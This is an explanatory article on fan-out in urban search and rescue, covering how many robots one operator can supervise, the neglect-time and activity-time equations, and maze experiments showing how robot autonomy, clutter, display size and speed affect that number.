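# Fan-out in urban search and rescue: how many robots one operator can manage, and why autonomy raises the number

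## Rescue robots and the people who run them

Urban search and rescue (USAR) is the work of finding and freeing people trapped in collapsed or damaged structures, and keeping them alive until an ambulance crew can take over. Since 2001, some rescue teams have used small tracked robots that drive into gaps in the rubble and drones that fly over or inside it. An operator directs one or more of these robots, and fan-out is the number one operator can keep usefully active at the same time. A high fan-out lets a small crew search many places at once without taking a rescuer away from other work for every robot.

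Rescue crews are small for the job they face. A full task force has 70 members to cover both day and night, according to *Urban Search & Rescue Program* (2023), the manual of California's emergency services office, Cal OES. Twenty-four of them serve in rescue squads, four search with dogs, and only two are technical search specialists, who look for victims with electronic equipment. The organisation chart has no post for a robot operator.

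### Why hours matter

Most rescues happen within 24 hours of a disaster, and the chance of survival drops with each day after that, according to CP24's *After an earthquake how long can trapped people survive* (2026). *Evaluation of the demographic characteristics and general health status of earthquake survivors* surveyed 2,317 people who lived through the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, including 331 who had been trapped under debris. Of those 331, 45.6% were out within two hours and about 85% within eight, while about 2% were trapped for more than a day. Because the survey included only survivors, it shows how early most trapped survivors got out, but it can't be used to estimate a buried person's chance of survival.

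A California task force has six hours to get ready to leave. If the Turkish figures are any guide, neighbours and local fire crews have by then freed most of the people who will be rescued alive, and the rest are harder to reach. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a 2008 handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, puts 80% of the survivors of urban disasters on or near the surface of the rubble, where rescuers can see them. Only 20% come from the interior, although most of the victims often lie there. That gap is the main argument for machines that can go deep into the rubble.

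Searching does not become pointless at a fixed hour, although rescuers speak of a "golden" 72 hours. *Surviving Collapsed Structure Entrapment after Earthquakes* (2012) reviewed 34 earthquakes between 1985 and 2004 and found media reports of rescues after the second day in 18 of them. The longest reliably reported survival in the review was 14 days. In 2010, rescuers in Port-au-Prince reached a 16-year-old girl after 15 days.

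*Golden Hours in Disaster Response and Early Clinical Outcomes* found no link between entrapment and death in hospital among patients who arrived in the first 24 hours after the 2023 earthquake. This does little to weaken the case for faster searches, because the sample did not include people who died in the rubble or on the way to hospital, the people a faster search might have saved.

### What the robots do

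In workshops in 2004 and 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked members of twenty federal task forces what they wanted from robots. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) lists their two top priorities as reconnaissance and primary search. The responders also described how the robots would get in: through a two-inch bore hole, through a triangular gap 24 inches across, through a doorway, or by air.

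Searching means going through a space quickly and completely to find victims or hazards. Reconnaissance covers more ground in less detail and gives the crew a map of what the disaster left. Robots also inspect structures so that an engineer can judge whether people may enter. Hearing a survivor's voice in the rubble is useful, but the squad can better decide where to dig if it has the survivor's position on a map, with the robot's route and the kind of debris along it. Satellite positioning is unreliable inside a ruin, so the robot has to build much of that map from its own sensor data.

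Rescuers use robots alongside older tools. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, Xinhua's *科普｜震后救援主要有哪些科技手段* (2026) listed camera probes on cables or poles, listening devices, radar that detects signs of life through debris, sniffer dogs and drones. Gouin-Peyrot's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres* (2026) reported that snake-shaped robots, remotely controlled by people, also went into the rubble there. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* credited Xtend drones with helping to save a man who had spent more than 72 hours under rubble, though the account appears to come from the company.

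### From the joystick to full autonomy

The attention a robot needs from its operator depends mostly on how much of the work it does without orders. Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of a four-storey apartment block. The ground floor, with six flats along a corridor, still stands, and a suitcase-sized tracked robot can enter through the front door.

With plain remote control, the operator steers while watching the robot itself, which works only until the robot enters the building. Inside, the operator needs the robot's camera. Teleoperation is driving or flying a robot from a distance by continuous manual control. The operator sits outside with a screen and a joystick, steers the robot down the corridor and into the first flat, and tilts the camera to look under a table. Because the control is continuous, the search stops if the operator looks away.

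Waypoints, which are places the robot must pass through on the way to its goal, relax this a little. The operator marks one at the far end of the corridor, and the robot drives there and steers around a fallen bookcase by itself. Messina and colleagues still class this as teleoperation if the operator has to set one short leg of the route after another without a break. Fan-out depends on how long the operator can turn to something else, and a two-metre leg gives them only a few seconds.

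As the legs of the route get longer and the orders broader, the operator moves to supervisory control, which means giving robots goals, watching their progress and stepping in when needed. The operator now tells the robot to search the six flats. The robot plans its route, draws the map and alerts the operator when its camera picks up something shaped like a person. The operator looks at the picture and decides whether to call a squad. When the robot gets stuck against a door in the fourth flat, the operator backs it out with the joystick and lets it carry on.

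In directed autonomy, a form of supervision suited to several robots, the robots choose and carry out their own tasks while the operator sets priorities or assigns some tasks. Suppose three more ground robots have entered the building and a drone is looking through the upper windows. Software divides the rooms among them. When a neighbour tells the crew that an elderly couple lived in the fifth flat, the operator moves that flat to the top of the list. The nearest free robot goes there, and the others continue without new instructions.

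At full autonomy the robots complete the whole mission, within set limits, without human intervention. They go in, search the floor, mark what they find and come out, and the crew reads the result. Even then, people would probably stay involved. Murphy and colleagues expected responders to want the information live and the option to change a robot's task. Drew (2021), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications*, expected humans to keep a role because a mistake in identifying a victim has such serious consequences. Drew also described sliding autonomy, in which a robot moves back and forth between levels of autonomy during a single run, as the robot in the fourth flat did.

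On the scale that Messina and colleagues describe, which runs up to 10, a robot's level of autonomy depends on the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the surroundings as well as the amount of human interaction, so it isn't fixed for a given machine. A robot that searched an intact corridor alone may need an operator to steer it by joystick for every metre of the floor above, where the ceiling has collapsed. A rescue team can therefore infer little about fan-out in rubble from measurements made in clear corridors, and somebody has to test the same robots in rubble to find out.

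### Robots per operator and people per robot

*Teams*, part of a survey of research on human-robot interaction, describes fan-out as an upper bound on the number of independent robots of one kind that a single person can manage. Researchers estimate it from how long a robot can work unattended and how much of the operator's time it then takes. The human-robot ratio is instead the total number of people a deployment needs for each robot. In 2008, Murphy and colleagues put it at two to three people per robot.

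The human-robot ratio counts everyone a deployment needs, including people who don't operate the robots, so it can be higher than the inverse of the fan-out. Suppose one operator supervises four ground robots, and a safety officer walks beside each robot with an emergency stop. The fan-out is 4, but the deployment has five people for four robots, so the human-robot ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. Inverting the fan-out would give 0.25, and a planner who used that figure would assign one person to a job that needs five.

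Better software makes the gap plainer. If the same operator can supervise eight robots, each still with its own safety officer, nine people run eight robots and the ratio is 1.125. Fan-out has doubled, and the number of people per robot has fallen by a tenth. In general, with *a* attendants for each robot and a fan-out of *F*,

people per robot = *a* + 1/*F*.

The ratio never falls below *a*, however large *F* becomes. A team in this position would reduce its crew far more by eliminating the need for walkers than by improving the operator's screen. The two measures are inverses of each other only when *a* is zero, meaning that the operators are the whole crew.

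Safety officers are easy to notice, but other helpers are more easily left out of the count. *Teams* notes that even where one person can manage several robots, the task may need somebody else to interpret the sensor data. If one person directs four robots while a colleague watches all four video feeds for survivors, a reported fan-out of 4 counts only the first person, though the work took two. The second person can be worth having, since Murphy and colleagues cite studies of ground rescue robots in which performance rose ninefold when two operators worked together. For this reason, some researchers would instead ask how many people it takes to run a given set of robots well, with robots passing from one person to another as the work requires.

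### Losing track and catching up

An operator who supervises several robots has to leave most of them alone most of the time. This reduces the operator's situation awareness, which is their grasp of where the robots are, what is around them and what will happen next. The usual definition, which Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels. In the apartment block, perception is noticing a grey slope on the screen. Comprehension is realising that the slope is a ceiling panel resting against a wall. Projection is expecting the robot to slide off if it tries to climb it.

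All three go out of date while the operator is attending to another robot. Suppose the operator spends five minutes freeing a second robot and then returns to the first, which has since turned two corners and stopped. The screen shows only a patch of wallpaper, seen from a camera about 10 cm above the floor. Before giving a sensible order, the operator has to work out which flat the robot is in, which way it is facing, what it has already searched and why it has stopped. This takes time and only brings the operator back up to date, without advancing the search. With more robots, the operator is away from each one for longer and may have more to catch up on at each return.

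Building this picture is slow even with one robot. Studies summarised by Murphy and colleagues found that ground robots inside collapsed buildings moved only 51% of the time, and that only 44% of the operator's activities directly involved navigation. Automating all the driving would have left the operator with more than half of those activities. The displays of that period were crude, and Murphy and colleagues recommend an interface that shows the camera view, the state of the robot and, if possible, a map with the robot on it. The map probably helps most after an absence, because it shows what the operator missed. Operators at disaster sites also often work with too little sleep and in some personal danger, and no display does much about that.

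### Two questions

Knowing how many robots one person can manage does not settle whether managing more of them finds more survivors.

More robots help only where there are more places to send them. Murphy and colleagues considered it speculative that one operator would run ten or more robots in rubble, partly because a collapse offered few openings that the robots of the time could explore, and those openings might lie in different teams' sectors. In their account, a ground robot made three or four runs of about 20 minutes in a shift of 12 to 14 hours. It was running for about a tenth of the shift at most and spent most of the shift on standby, so a second robot would mostly have waited too. More robots could help after a large earthquake, when rescuers may have thousands of small buildings to check and searching them in parallel could save hours.

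Finding people is only one stage of a rescue. When one team detects a possible survivor, a second team comes to verify it, and getting the person out usually takes another four to ten hours. If ten robots report more people than the squads can dig for, the rescue is limited by digging rather than searching. But a count of survivors found undervalues some useful work, because a robot that shows a basement is empty frees a squad to dig elsewhere.

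Real disasters have so far provided little evidence about how many robots one operator can manage or why autonomy raises that number. Drew counted at least 40 documented robot deployments between 2001 and 2021. Only four involved three or more robots at once, and the robots did not explicitly cooperate in any of them.

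## The fan-out equations and what they predict

Few robots have worked side by side at real disasters, so researchers mostly estimate fan-out by calculating how many other robots an operator can attend to before the first one needs attention again. Researchers at Brigham Young University published two versions of the equation in 2003 and 2004. The two can give different answers for the same robot because they count slightly different things.

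### How a neglected robot loses effectiveness

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) starts from a simple robot. Its operator gives it a compass direction and a distance, and it drives in a straight line until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle. Its effectiveness at any moment is the speed at which it approaches its target. On a single leg, effectiveness stays level and then drops to zero. Over many legs, the stops come at different times, so the average declines gradually. The neglect curve plots this average against the time since the operator last attended to the robot.

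Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the lowest effectiveness acceptable for the mission. Neglect time (NT) is how long the curve takes to fall to that threshold.

The curve depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Lengthening a corridor does not change the curve if the amount of fallen furniture per metre stays the same, but more furniture per metre makes the curve fall sooner. Momentary effectiveness can also mislead. A robot driving quickly into a dead end scores well until it stops, although it will have to undo that progress.

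Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured such curves in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, using 40 students and simulated robots. Other tasks kept each student away from a robot for a set time. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that had instructions only for the next junction, or that needed a joystick, had fallen to zero or close to it.

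They then tried the first two schemes on a real robot in a condemned building. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but this time the junction-by-junction robot reached a higher peak performance. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so a waypoint the operator placed on the map did not always match the right spot on the floor. A robot that has to map a ruined building as it goes will probably have the same problem.

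The performance threshold matters as much as the robot. As Crandall and colleagues point out, a high threshold means the operator can leave a robot alone only briefly. A low one allows more time away, but the operator may then need longer to help the robot because its performance has dropped further. Saying that one person can run eight robots means little without specifying how well each must perform.

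### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Interaction time (IT) is the operator time a robot takes at each visit, thinking included. The robot alternates between visits and neglect, so one full cycle lasts IT + NT. Robot attention demand is the operator's share of that cycle:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT).

What remains is the operator's free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand.

Fan-out is the number of robots whose demands add up to the whole of the operator's time:

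fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich write interaction effort (IE) where these formulas have IT, because they could not time the operator's thinking directly.

A ground robot that needs 20 seconds of attention and then searches for 100 seconds by itself has an attention demand of 20/120, or one sixth. The operator's free time is five sixths, and the fan-out is 6. Crandall and colleagues explain the "plus one" by counting visits. Five 20-second visits fit into the 100 seconds when the first robot can be left alone, so the operator can manage five other robots plus the first. A drone that the operator flies by hand has a neglect time near zero, so it demands all of the operator's attention and its fan-out is 1.

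The equation assumes that supervising robots is the operator's whole job, but the operator can also use free time for other work. If radio calls and video from the six flats take 40 seconds of every 120, only 80 seconds are left for visits, and the operator can manage four robots instead of six.

Mixed teams need a stricter check. Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If a drone can be left for 30 seconds and two ground robots each need 20 seconds of attention, the operator gets back to the drone 10 seconds too late, even if the ground robots can be left for minutes.

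### Counting active robots instead

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) initially measured neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than those they saw when people operated the robots. On video, operators turned robots round before a dead end and set short, safe goals when they doubted that a robot could manage a longer one. Robots also often kept moving while the operator was attending to them, which the measurement could not account for.

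They therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. It is easier to record, and it includes what operators really do. Their equation is

fan-out = AT / IT.

Activity time and neglect time are linked by the overlap *O*, the share of interaction time in which the robot is also active:

AT = *O* × IT + NT.

Dividing by IT gives a fan-out of NT/IT + *O*, compared with NT/IT + 1 in the 2003 version. The two agree when *O* is 1 and differ by one robot when *O* is 0. For a car, *O* is close to 1 because the car is nearly always moving while the driver steers, and one person can drive only one car. For a factory robot, *O* is 0 because the robot stands still during a day of setup. It then runs for months, so its fan-out is very high and a difference of one robot doesn't matter.

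For the ground robot with 20 seconds of attention and 100 seconds of neglect, the 2003 equation gives 6. If the robot stands still during each visit, the 2004 equation gives 5. Both are right, because the 2003 equation counts all the robots in rotation and the 2004 equation counts only those that are active. With six robots, the operator returns to each one 100 seconds after leaving it, just as its neglect time runs out. At any moment, five robots are searching and one is standing still while the operator deals with it.

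The difference can be large in a small team. A stationary robot that needs 20 seconds of attention for every 20 seconds alone has a fan-out of 2 by one equation and 1 by the other. The second equation can give less than 1, which means the operator can't keep even one robot active all the time. The ground robots in collapsed buildings that moved only 51% of the time would have a fan-out of about 0.5 by this equation if their operators never looked away and only movement counted as activity. Counting only movement would leave out useful work, such as when a robot stops so that its operator can look under a table.

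Because much of interaction time is thought, Olsen and Wood infer interaction effort from measured fan-out. They give the operator more robots than anyone could use, count the active ones at regular intervals, and take the average as the fan-out. Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out. If robots stay active for 90 seconds after a command and 4.5 are active on average, the effort is 20. If a better screen raises the average to 6 with the same robots, the effort falls to 15.

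Olsen and Wood use the resulting effort value to compare interfaces and do not claim that it is a true number of seconds. The value also depends on the equation being right. If the equation is right, robots of different ability should give the same effort value when operated through the same interface, and in the mazes they mostly did.

### Why autonomy raises fan-out

Autonomy can lengthen neglect time and shorten interaction time. The simple robot stops at the first bookcase. The operator can leave a robot for longer if it can bounce off obstacles and carry on. With local vision, it can also recognise and avoid dead ends. Olsen and Wood expect operators to trust such a robot more and therefore leave it alone for more of the time it could manage by itself.

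Doubling neglect time from 100 to 200 seconds raises the ground robot's fan-out from 6 to 11. Halving each visit to 10 seconds also gives 11. A robot can shorten visits by suggesting a route when it has a problem, because the operator then only has to approve the route. With both improvements, the fan-out is 21.

The second improvement is less certain than the first because software deals most easily with simple problems. The problems left for the operator may be harder on average, so visits could become longer as they become rarer. Conditions in a collapsed building are often unexpected, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that in unexpected conditions an operator may not understand the situation well enough to tell whether the automation is working.

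### When it does not

A capable robot can still have a low fan-out if it takes a long time to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine one that takes orders in formal logic and then reasons independently for a long time. If each order took 75 seconds to write and the robot then ran for 300 seconds, its fan-out would be 5, which is lower than that of the simpler ground robot. They make a similar point about engineers who keep reprogramming a robot to improve it, since that work also takes human time, even if the operator never sees it.

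Distrust can cancel the benefit. If the operator of the ground robot spends 20 seconds giving an order and then watches the robot for 60 of its 100 seconds of activity, the operator spends 80 seconds on it in each cycle and has 40 left for anything else. The robot's autonomy and activity time haven't changed, but the fan-out drops from 6 to 1.5 by the 2003 equation, and from 5 to 1.25 by the 2004 equation.

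*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Expertise had a smaller effect than the robot's situation. Experts also guided the robot away from the trouble spot, whereas less experienced people often placed waypoints that caused detours. Rescuers who rarely use robots may therefore get a lower fan-out from the same machines than the people who tested them. They also have more reason to be wary than most test subjects, because real robots crash and Olsen and Wood's simulated robots never did.

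Finally, fan-out can be higher because the robot is slow. At half speed, the ground robot takes 200 seconds to reach the point where it used to stop after 100. If it stands still during visits, the active fan-out doubles from 5 to 10, but ten robots at half speed cover only as much floor as five at full speed in the same time. The higher fan-out is progress only if moving slowly improves the search itself, for example by giving a camera time to pick out a hand in the debris.

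### The four parts of a visit

The equations so far use the same interaction time for every team size. Olsen and Wood doubt that it stays constant. They divide each visit to a robot into four parts and expect two of those parts to take longer as robots are added.

In monitoring and selection, the operator reviews the robots and decides which one to attend to next. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of doing this, using the example of a security guard with many cameras. The system can show each camera in turn, which takes no effort from the guard but may miss an intruder. The guard can choose from all the pictures, which gives better choices but takes longer as the number of pictures grows. With *F* robots, they expect the effort of finding a suitable one to grow in proportion to log *F* or *F*, and the effort of finding the best one to grow perhaps in proportion to *F* log *F*. The third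 way is to have software choose the picture with the most movement, but on a windy night it may keep choosing pictures of trees. In a rescue, software that looks for lack of progress could similarly keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that the team should abandon.

Context switching is the catching up an operator does after a robot is selected. A good map on the screen shortens it. It takes longer with a mixed team, because the operator must also recall what the selected robot can do. Automatic selection doesn't remove the need to catch up, and may make it take longer because the operator doesn't know why the software chose that robot. Olsen and Goodrich think context switching is probably the biggest reason fan-out has an upper limit, however capable the robots are.

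Problem solving comes next, when the operator decides what the robot should do. This depends mainly on how hard the task is and how well the operator understands the robot, and very little on the number of robots. Software can take over part of it. The operator then turns the decision into inputs, a step called command expression. Most of the effort in this step goes into translating "look behind that door" into commands the controls accept, and little into moving the mouse or joystick.

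If selection and catching up take longer as the team grows, fan-out cannot rise in proportion to neglect time. The table shows how much this could matter, using the 2003 equation with invented visit times. Each visit to a ground robot takes 8 seconds of problem solving and command, plus 2 seconds of selection and catching up for every robot in the team. At the starting point of six robots, a visit still takes 20 seconds.

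| Neglect time | Fan-out if visits always take 20 s | Fan-out if visits grow with the team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 6 | 6 |
| 200 s | 11 | 8.8 |
| 400 s | 21 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 s | 51 | 21 |

If robots can work alone for ten times as long, one operator can manage only three and a half times as many. In large teams, doubling the fan-out takes about four times the neglect time. Selection effort would limit fan-out less if it rose with log *F*, and better displays could reduce it further.

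In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people supervise two, four, six or eight simulated robots, using a shared map and on-screen warnings. Visits were slightly shorter in the larger teams, by about two seconds between two robots and eight, but these times exclude the time spent choosing a robot, which was counted separately. People with more robots were also worse at choosing the one that most needed attention. The slowdown in the table is still plausible for teams of more than eight robots or for poorer displays, but this experiment does not confirm it.

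### Using the equation to choose a team size

Crandall and Cummings tried to predict the best team size from measured timings. Their teams did best with four to six robots, but the 2003 equation gave a number in that range only when the timings came from teams of six or eight. Timings from smaller teams gave estimates that were too low. Operators with only two robots had little else to do and micromanaged them, which shortened neglect periods. They also sent the robots on shorter trips. Neglect time therefore depended partly on how many robots the operator already had, so a rescue team that timed an operator with two robots could underestimate how many more to buy.

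Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used the 2004 equation to choose fleet sizes for a simulated drone inspection of five buildings. They estimated from their study's design that each drone would need its pilot about once every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, rescue it from a bad satellite signal or change its route. In trial runs, each interaction took an average of 24.81 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives 10.6 drones.

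Ten drones would take up 94% of the pilot's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance suffered once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow seven drones.

Six experienced pilots then tried fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in the fleet of 5, 38.2 in the fleet of 10 and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. The equation roughly predicts this drop after ten drones. The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell earlier, from a score of 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten, and hardly changed with 15.

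Fifteen drones still covered more points in total than ten, about 480 against 380. There were only 532 points to cover, so some of the drop in points per drone may have come from a shortage of work. Olsen and Goodrich call it task saturation when the task, not the operator, limits how many robots are useful. Xu and colleagues say they have not tested their system on time-critical work such as search and rescue.

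When robots rarely need help, the equation can give large numbers. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports timings for a single robot practising several laboratory tasks. In the test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of intervention, so ten such robots would occupy 31% of one person's time. By the same arithmetic, one person could manage 32. *Reverse to Advance* presents its ten-robot figures as estimates and cautions that averages do not cap how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait time to the denominator of the 2003 equation, which lowers the fan-out.

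*Teams* describes fan-out as only a guideline for designers, insufficient for deciding when a robot should change its level of autonomy during a mission. Because fan-out is a long-run average, the software can't use it to detect that an operator currently has three stuck robots.

### Robots that do not affect one another

Both equations assume that the robots work independently. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The operator then attends to each robot separately, and the robots' individual results add up to the team's total.

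Robots in one building do not stay independent in this sense for long. Two of them can block each other in a corridor, or one can map a room that another would have had to explore. Under directed autonomy, robots also take over one another's tasks. If two robots have to coordinate to finish a job, the operator may also have to manage that coordination, which the equations leave out.

Dependence can also help. Crandall and colleagues gave people three robots and three goals at a time, and any robot could collect any goal. In the more complicated surroundings, people with the simpler robots finished much faster than the model predicted. They posted robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear nearby and ignored any robot whose area stayed empty. The model assumed all three robots needed regular attention.

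*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that one order can also serve several robots. If the operator of the ground robots can use a single 20-second command to send four of them to search a floor, each robot takes only 5 seconds of the operator's time. The 2003 equation then allows six groups of four, or 24 robots, instead of six single robots. But this works only while the same order suits all four. Once each robot is stuck on a different piece of debris, the operator has to help them one by one.

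## Maze experiments that measured fan-out directly

Olsen and Wood tested their fan-out equation by having people race teams of simulated robots through mazes. They needed a way to measure fan-out without assuming the equation was right, and they considered two.

### Counting results or counting active robots

One way to measure fan-out is to find the team size at which adding robots stops improving performance. Researchers give an operator one robot, then two, then three, and record each team's performance, such as how long it takes to find every target. Performance improves until the operator has no attention left. It then levels off, or gets worse if the extra robots still need attention.

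This method directly shows whether another robot helps a rescue team, but it is slow. If the plateau probably lies somewhere between 4 and 12 robots, researchers have to test each team size in that range. Each size needs many runs because people and mazes differ, and a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

Olsen and Wood instead gave each operator more robots than anyone could use and averaged the number that were active. This method requires testing only one team size. The surplus robots take up some of the operator's attention, so Olsen and Wood treat the result as an estimate, good enough for comparing designs.

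All the fan-outs they report come from this active count. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but the plateau curve in their paper only illustrates the idea.

### The races

Software generated the mazes at random and checked that a robot could reach every target. The operator had to get a robot to touch all the targets as quickly as possible. Each robot had a goal, shown as a small square, which the operator dragged to wherever the robot should go next. The controls were the same for three types of robot, which differed only in how they dealt with obstacles:

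- A *simple* robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- A *bounce* robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to the goal. It never backed up, so dead ends trapped it.
- A *plan* robot could detect all the obstacles within a fixed radius and worked out the shortest way round them, planning again after every move. Only dead ends larger than its radius trapped it.

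In the races, the screen hid any part of the maze that no robot had visited.

The first participants were university students who worked alone for pay. Some made little effort, and videotapes showed that they could easily have kept more robots going. Olsen and Wood then put eight people in a room with identical workstations and mazes, and gave cash prizes to the first three in each race. Fan-out rose and became more uniform. The published figures therefore come from people trying hard for a short time, and a rescuer near the end of a 12-hour shift may not match them.

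In the first competition, eight people ran eight races each, with 18 robots, 10 targets and an obstacle density of 35%. The second was identical except that the density was 22%. The paper gives no unit for activity time.

| Obstacle density | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
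| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Dividing the averages in the table gives slightly different effort values, probably because Olsen and Wood calculated the effort for each run before averaging.

Better obstacle avoidance raised fan-out considerably, but the gain was smaller in cluttered mazes. The plan robots had almost five times the fan-out of the simple ones in the more open mazes and three and a half times in the more cluttered ones. When obstacle density rose from 22% to 35%, fan-out fell by 44% for the plan robots and 21% for the simple robots. A test in open corridors would therefore overestimate fan-out most for the robots with the best obstacle avoidance.

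### A steady pace of commands

The three robot types shared an interface, so the equation predicts the same interaction effort for all of them. In the first competition, fan-out more than tripled from the simple robots to the plan robots, while effort stayed between 2.77 and 3.06. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the types in either competition.

When fan-out comes from the average number of active robots, interaction effort always equals the average time between commands, a plainer meaning that they do not mention. Suppose an operator gives 100 commands in 300 seconds, or one every 3 seconds, and each keeps a robot active for an average of 15 seconds. That makes 1,500 seconds of robot activity in 300 seconds, so five robots are active on average. Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out, so it is 15 divided by 5, or 3 seconds, the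 same as the average time between commands.

The races therefore showed that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, rather than slowing down when they had more robots to think about. Autonomy raised fan-out because each command kept a robot going for longer. The prizes mattered to the measurement because the effort value can't distinguish a poor interface from a slow or bored operator.

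The evidence that effort is constant is also weaker than the first competition suggests. In the more open mazes, effort was 26% higher with the bounce robots than with the plan robots. A gap of that size can arise by chance with so few participants, but it is as large as the effect Olsen and Wood later attributed to a worse display.

More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models both overestimated measured fan-out. They attribute this to neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can work by itself with how long its operator thinks it can. Their own model separates the two, and in it fan-out falls further below what the robots would allow as the gap between them grows. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed that the new model was more accurate in a different test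 setting. The explanation also fits Olsen and Wood's video recordings, in which operators stepped in before their robots needed them.

### The small screen

For a third competition, Olsen and Wood used the 35% mazes again but reduced the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600. The maze no longer fit on the screen, so operators had to scroll.

| Robot | Fan-out, full view | Fan-out, scrolling | Effort, full view | Effort, scrolling | Rise in effort |
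|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Plan | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

Effort rose with the worse display, as expected of a measure of interface quality. But it rose almost twice as much for the simple robots, even though all three types still had the same controls. This time the difference between the simple robots and the others was statistically significant, which contradicts the equation.

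Olsen and Wood attribute this to a change in the operator's work when fan-out is very low. With a fan-out of 1.12, the operator was tied to a single robot and spent nearly all the time entering commands and very little planning. Operators of the bounce and plan robots spent more of their time deciding what to do. Scrolling probably slows dragging a goal more than deciding where to put it, so it would hurt the simple robots' operators most. The equation therefore works least well for robots that need almost constant driving, which include most of the robots that rescue teams have used in rubble.

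### Faster robots, lower fan-out

In a fourth competition, they varied the robots' speed but kept the mazes and full-size display from the first. Higher speed shortens activity time without changing the robot's intelligence or the interface. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, is speed multiplied by fan-out, which gives the combined distance the active robots travel per unit of time.

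| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Activity time | Effort | Speed × fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

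Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out by about two thirds and hardly changed the combined distance. A simple robot drives to the next obstacle at any speed, so each command moves it roughly the same distance through the maze, and the operator can give only a limited number of commands. A buyer who compared fan-outs would choose the slowest robots and need more of them to cover no more floor than the fastest ones.

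With the bounce robots, fan-out was misleading. It fell by 64% between the lowest speed and the highest, while the combined distance the robots travelled rose by 82%. One reason for the greater distance may be that operators gave commands more often, since effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood see the fall in effort as a sign that choosing a robot and catching up on its situation take less time when fewer robots are active.

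Distance is only a rough measure of how much the robots searched, because they can cross the same floor twice. Olsen and Wood defined effectiveness as the time it took to touch every target, but their tables leave out the finishing times, so they don't show whether the robots reached all the targets sooner when fan-out was higher.

### Busy robots and finished work

Crandall and Cummings looked for the plateau by giving people two, four, six or eight robots. The robots had eight minutes to bring objects out of an unfamiliar maze. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for recognising something in a video image. The robot then carried the object to an exit. When time ran out, the maze "blew up", and the operator lost a point for each robot still inside.

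Teams of two robots brought out just under eight objects on average. Teams of six brought out about three more, and teams of eight did no better than teams of six. These totals understate the larger teams' work, because those teams fetched more objects from deep inside the maze. But the teams of six and eight also lost more robots than the smaller teams, partly because operators sent too many in near the end.

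Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give timings that can be used to calculate the average number of active robots, for comparison with these results. In teams of eight, a robot spent an average of 16 seconds with the operator, 52 seconds working alone and 68 seconds waiting for attention. Each robot was idle half the time, so the equivalent of four robots were in use. The same calculation gives 1.6 for teams of two, 2.7 for teams of four and 3.4 for teams of six.

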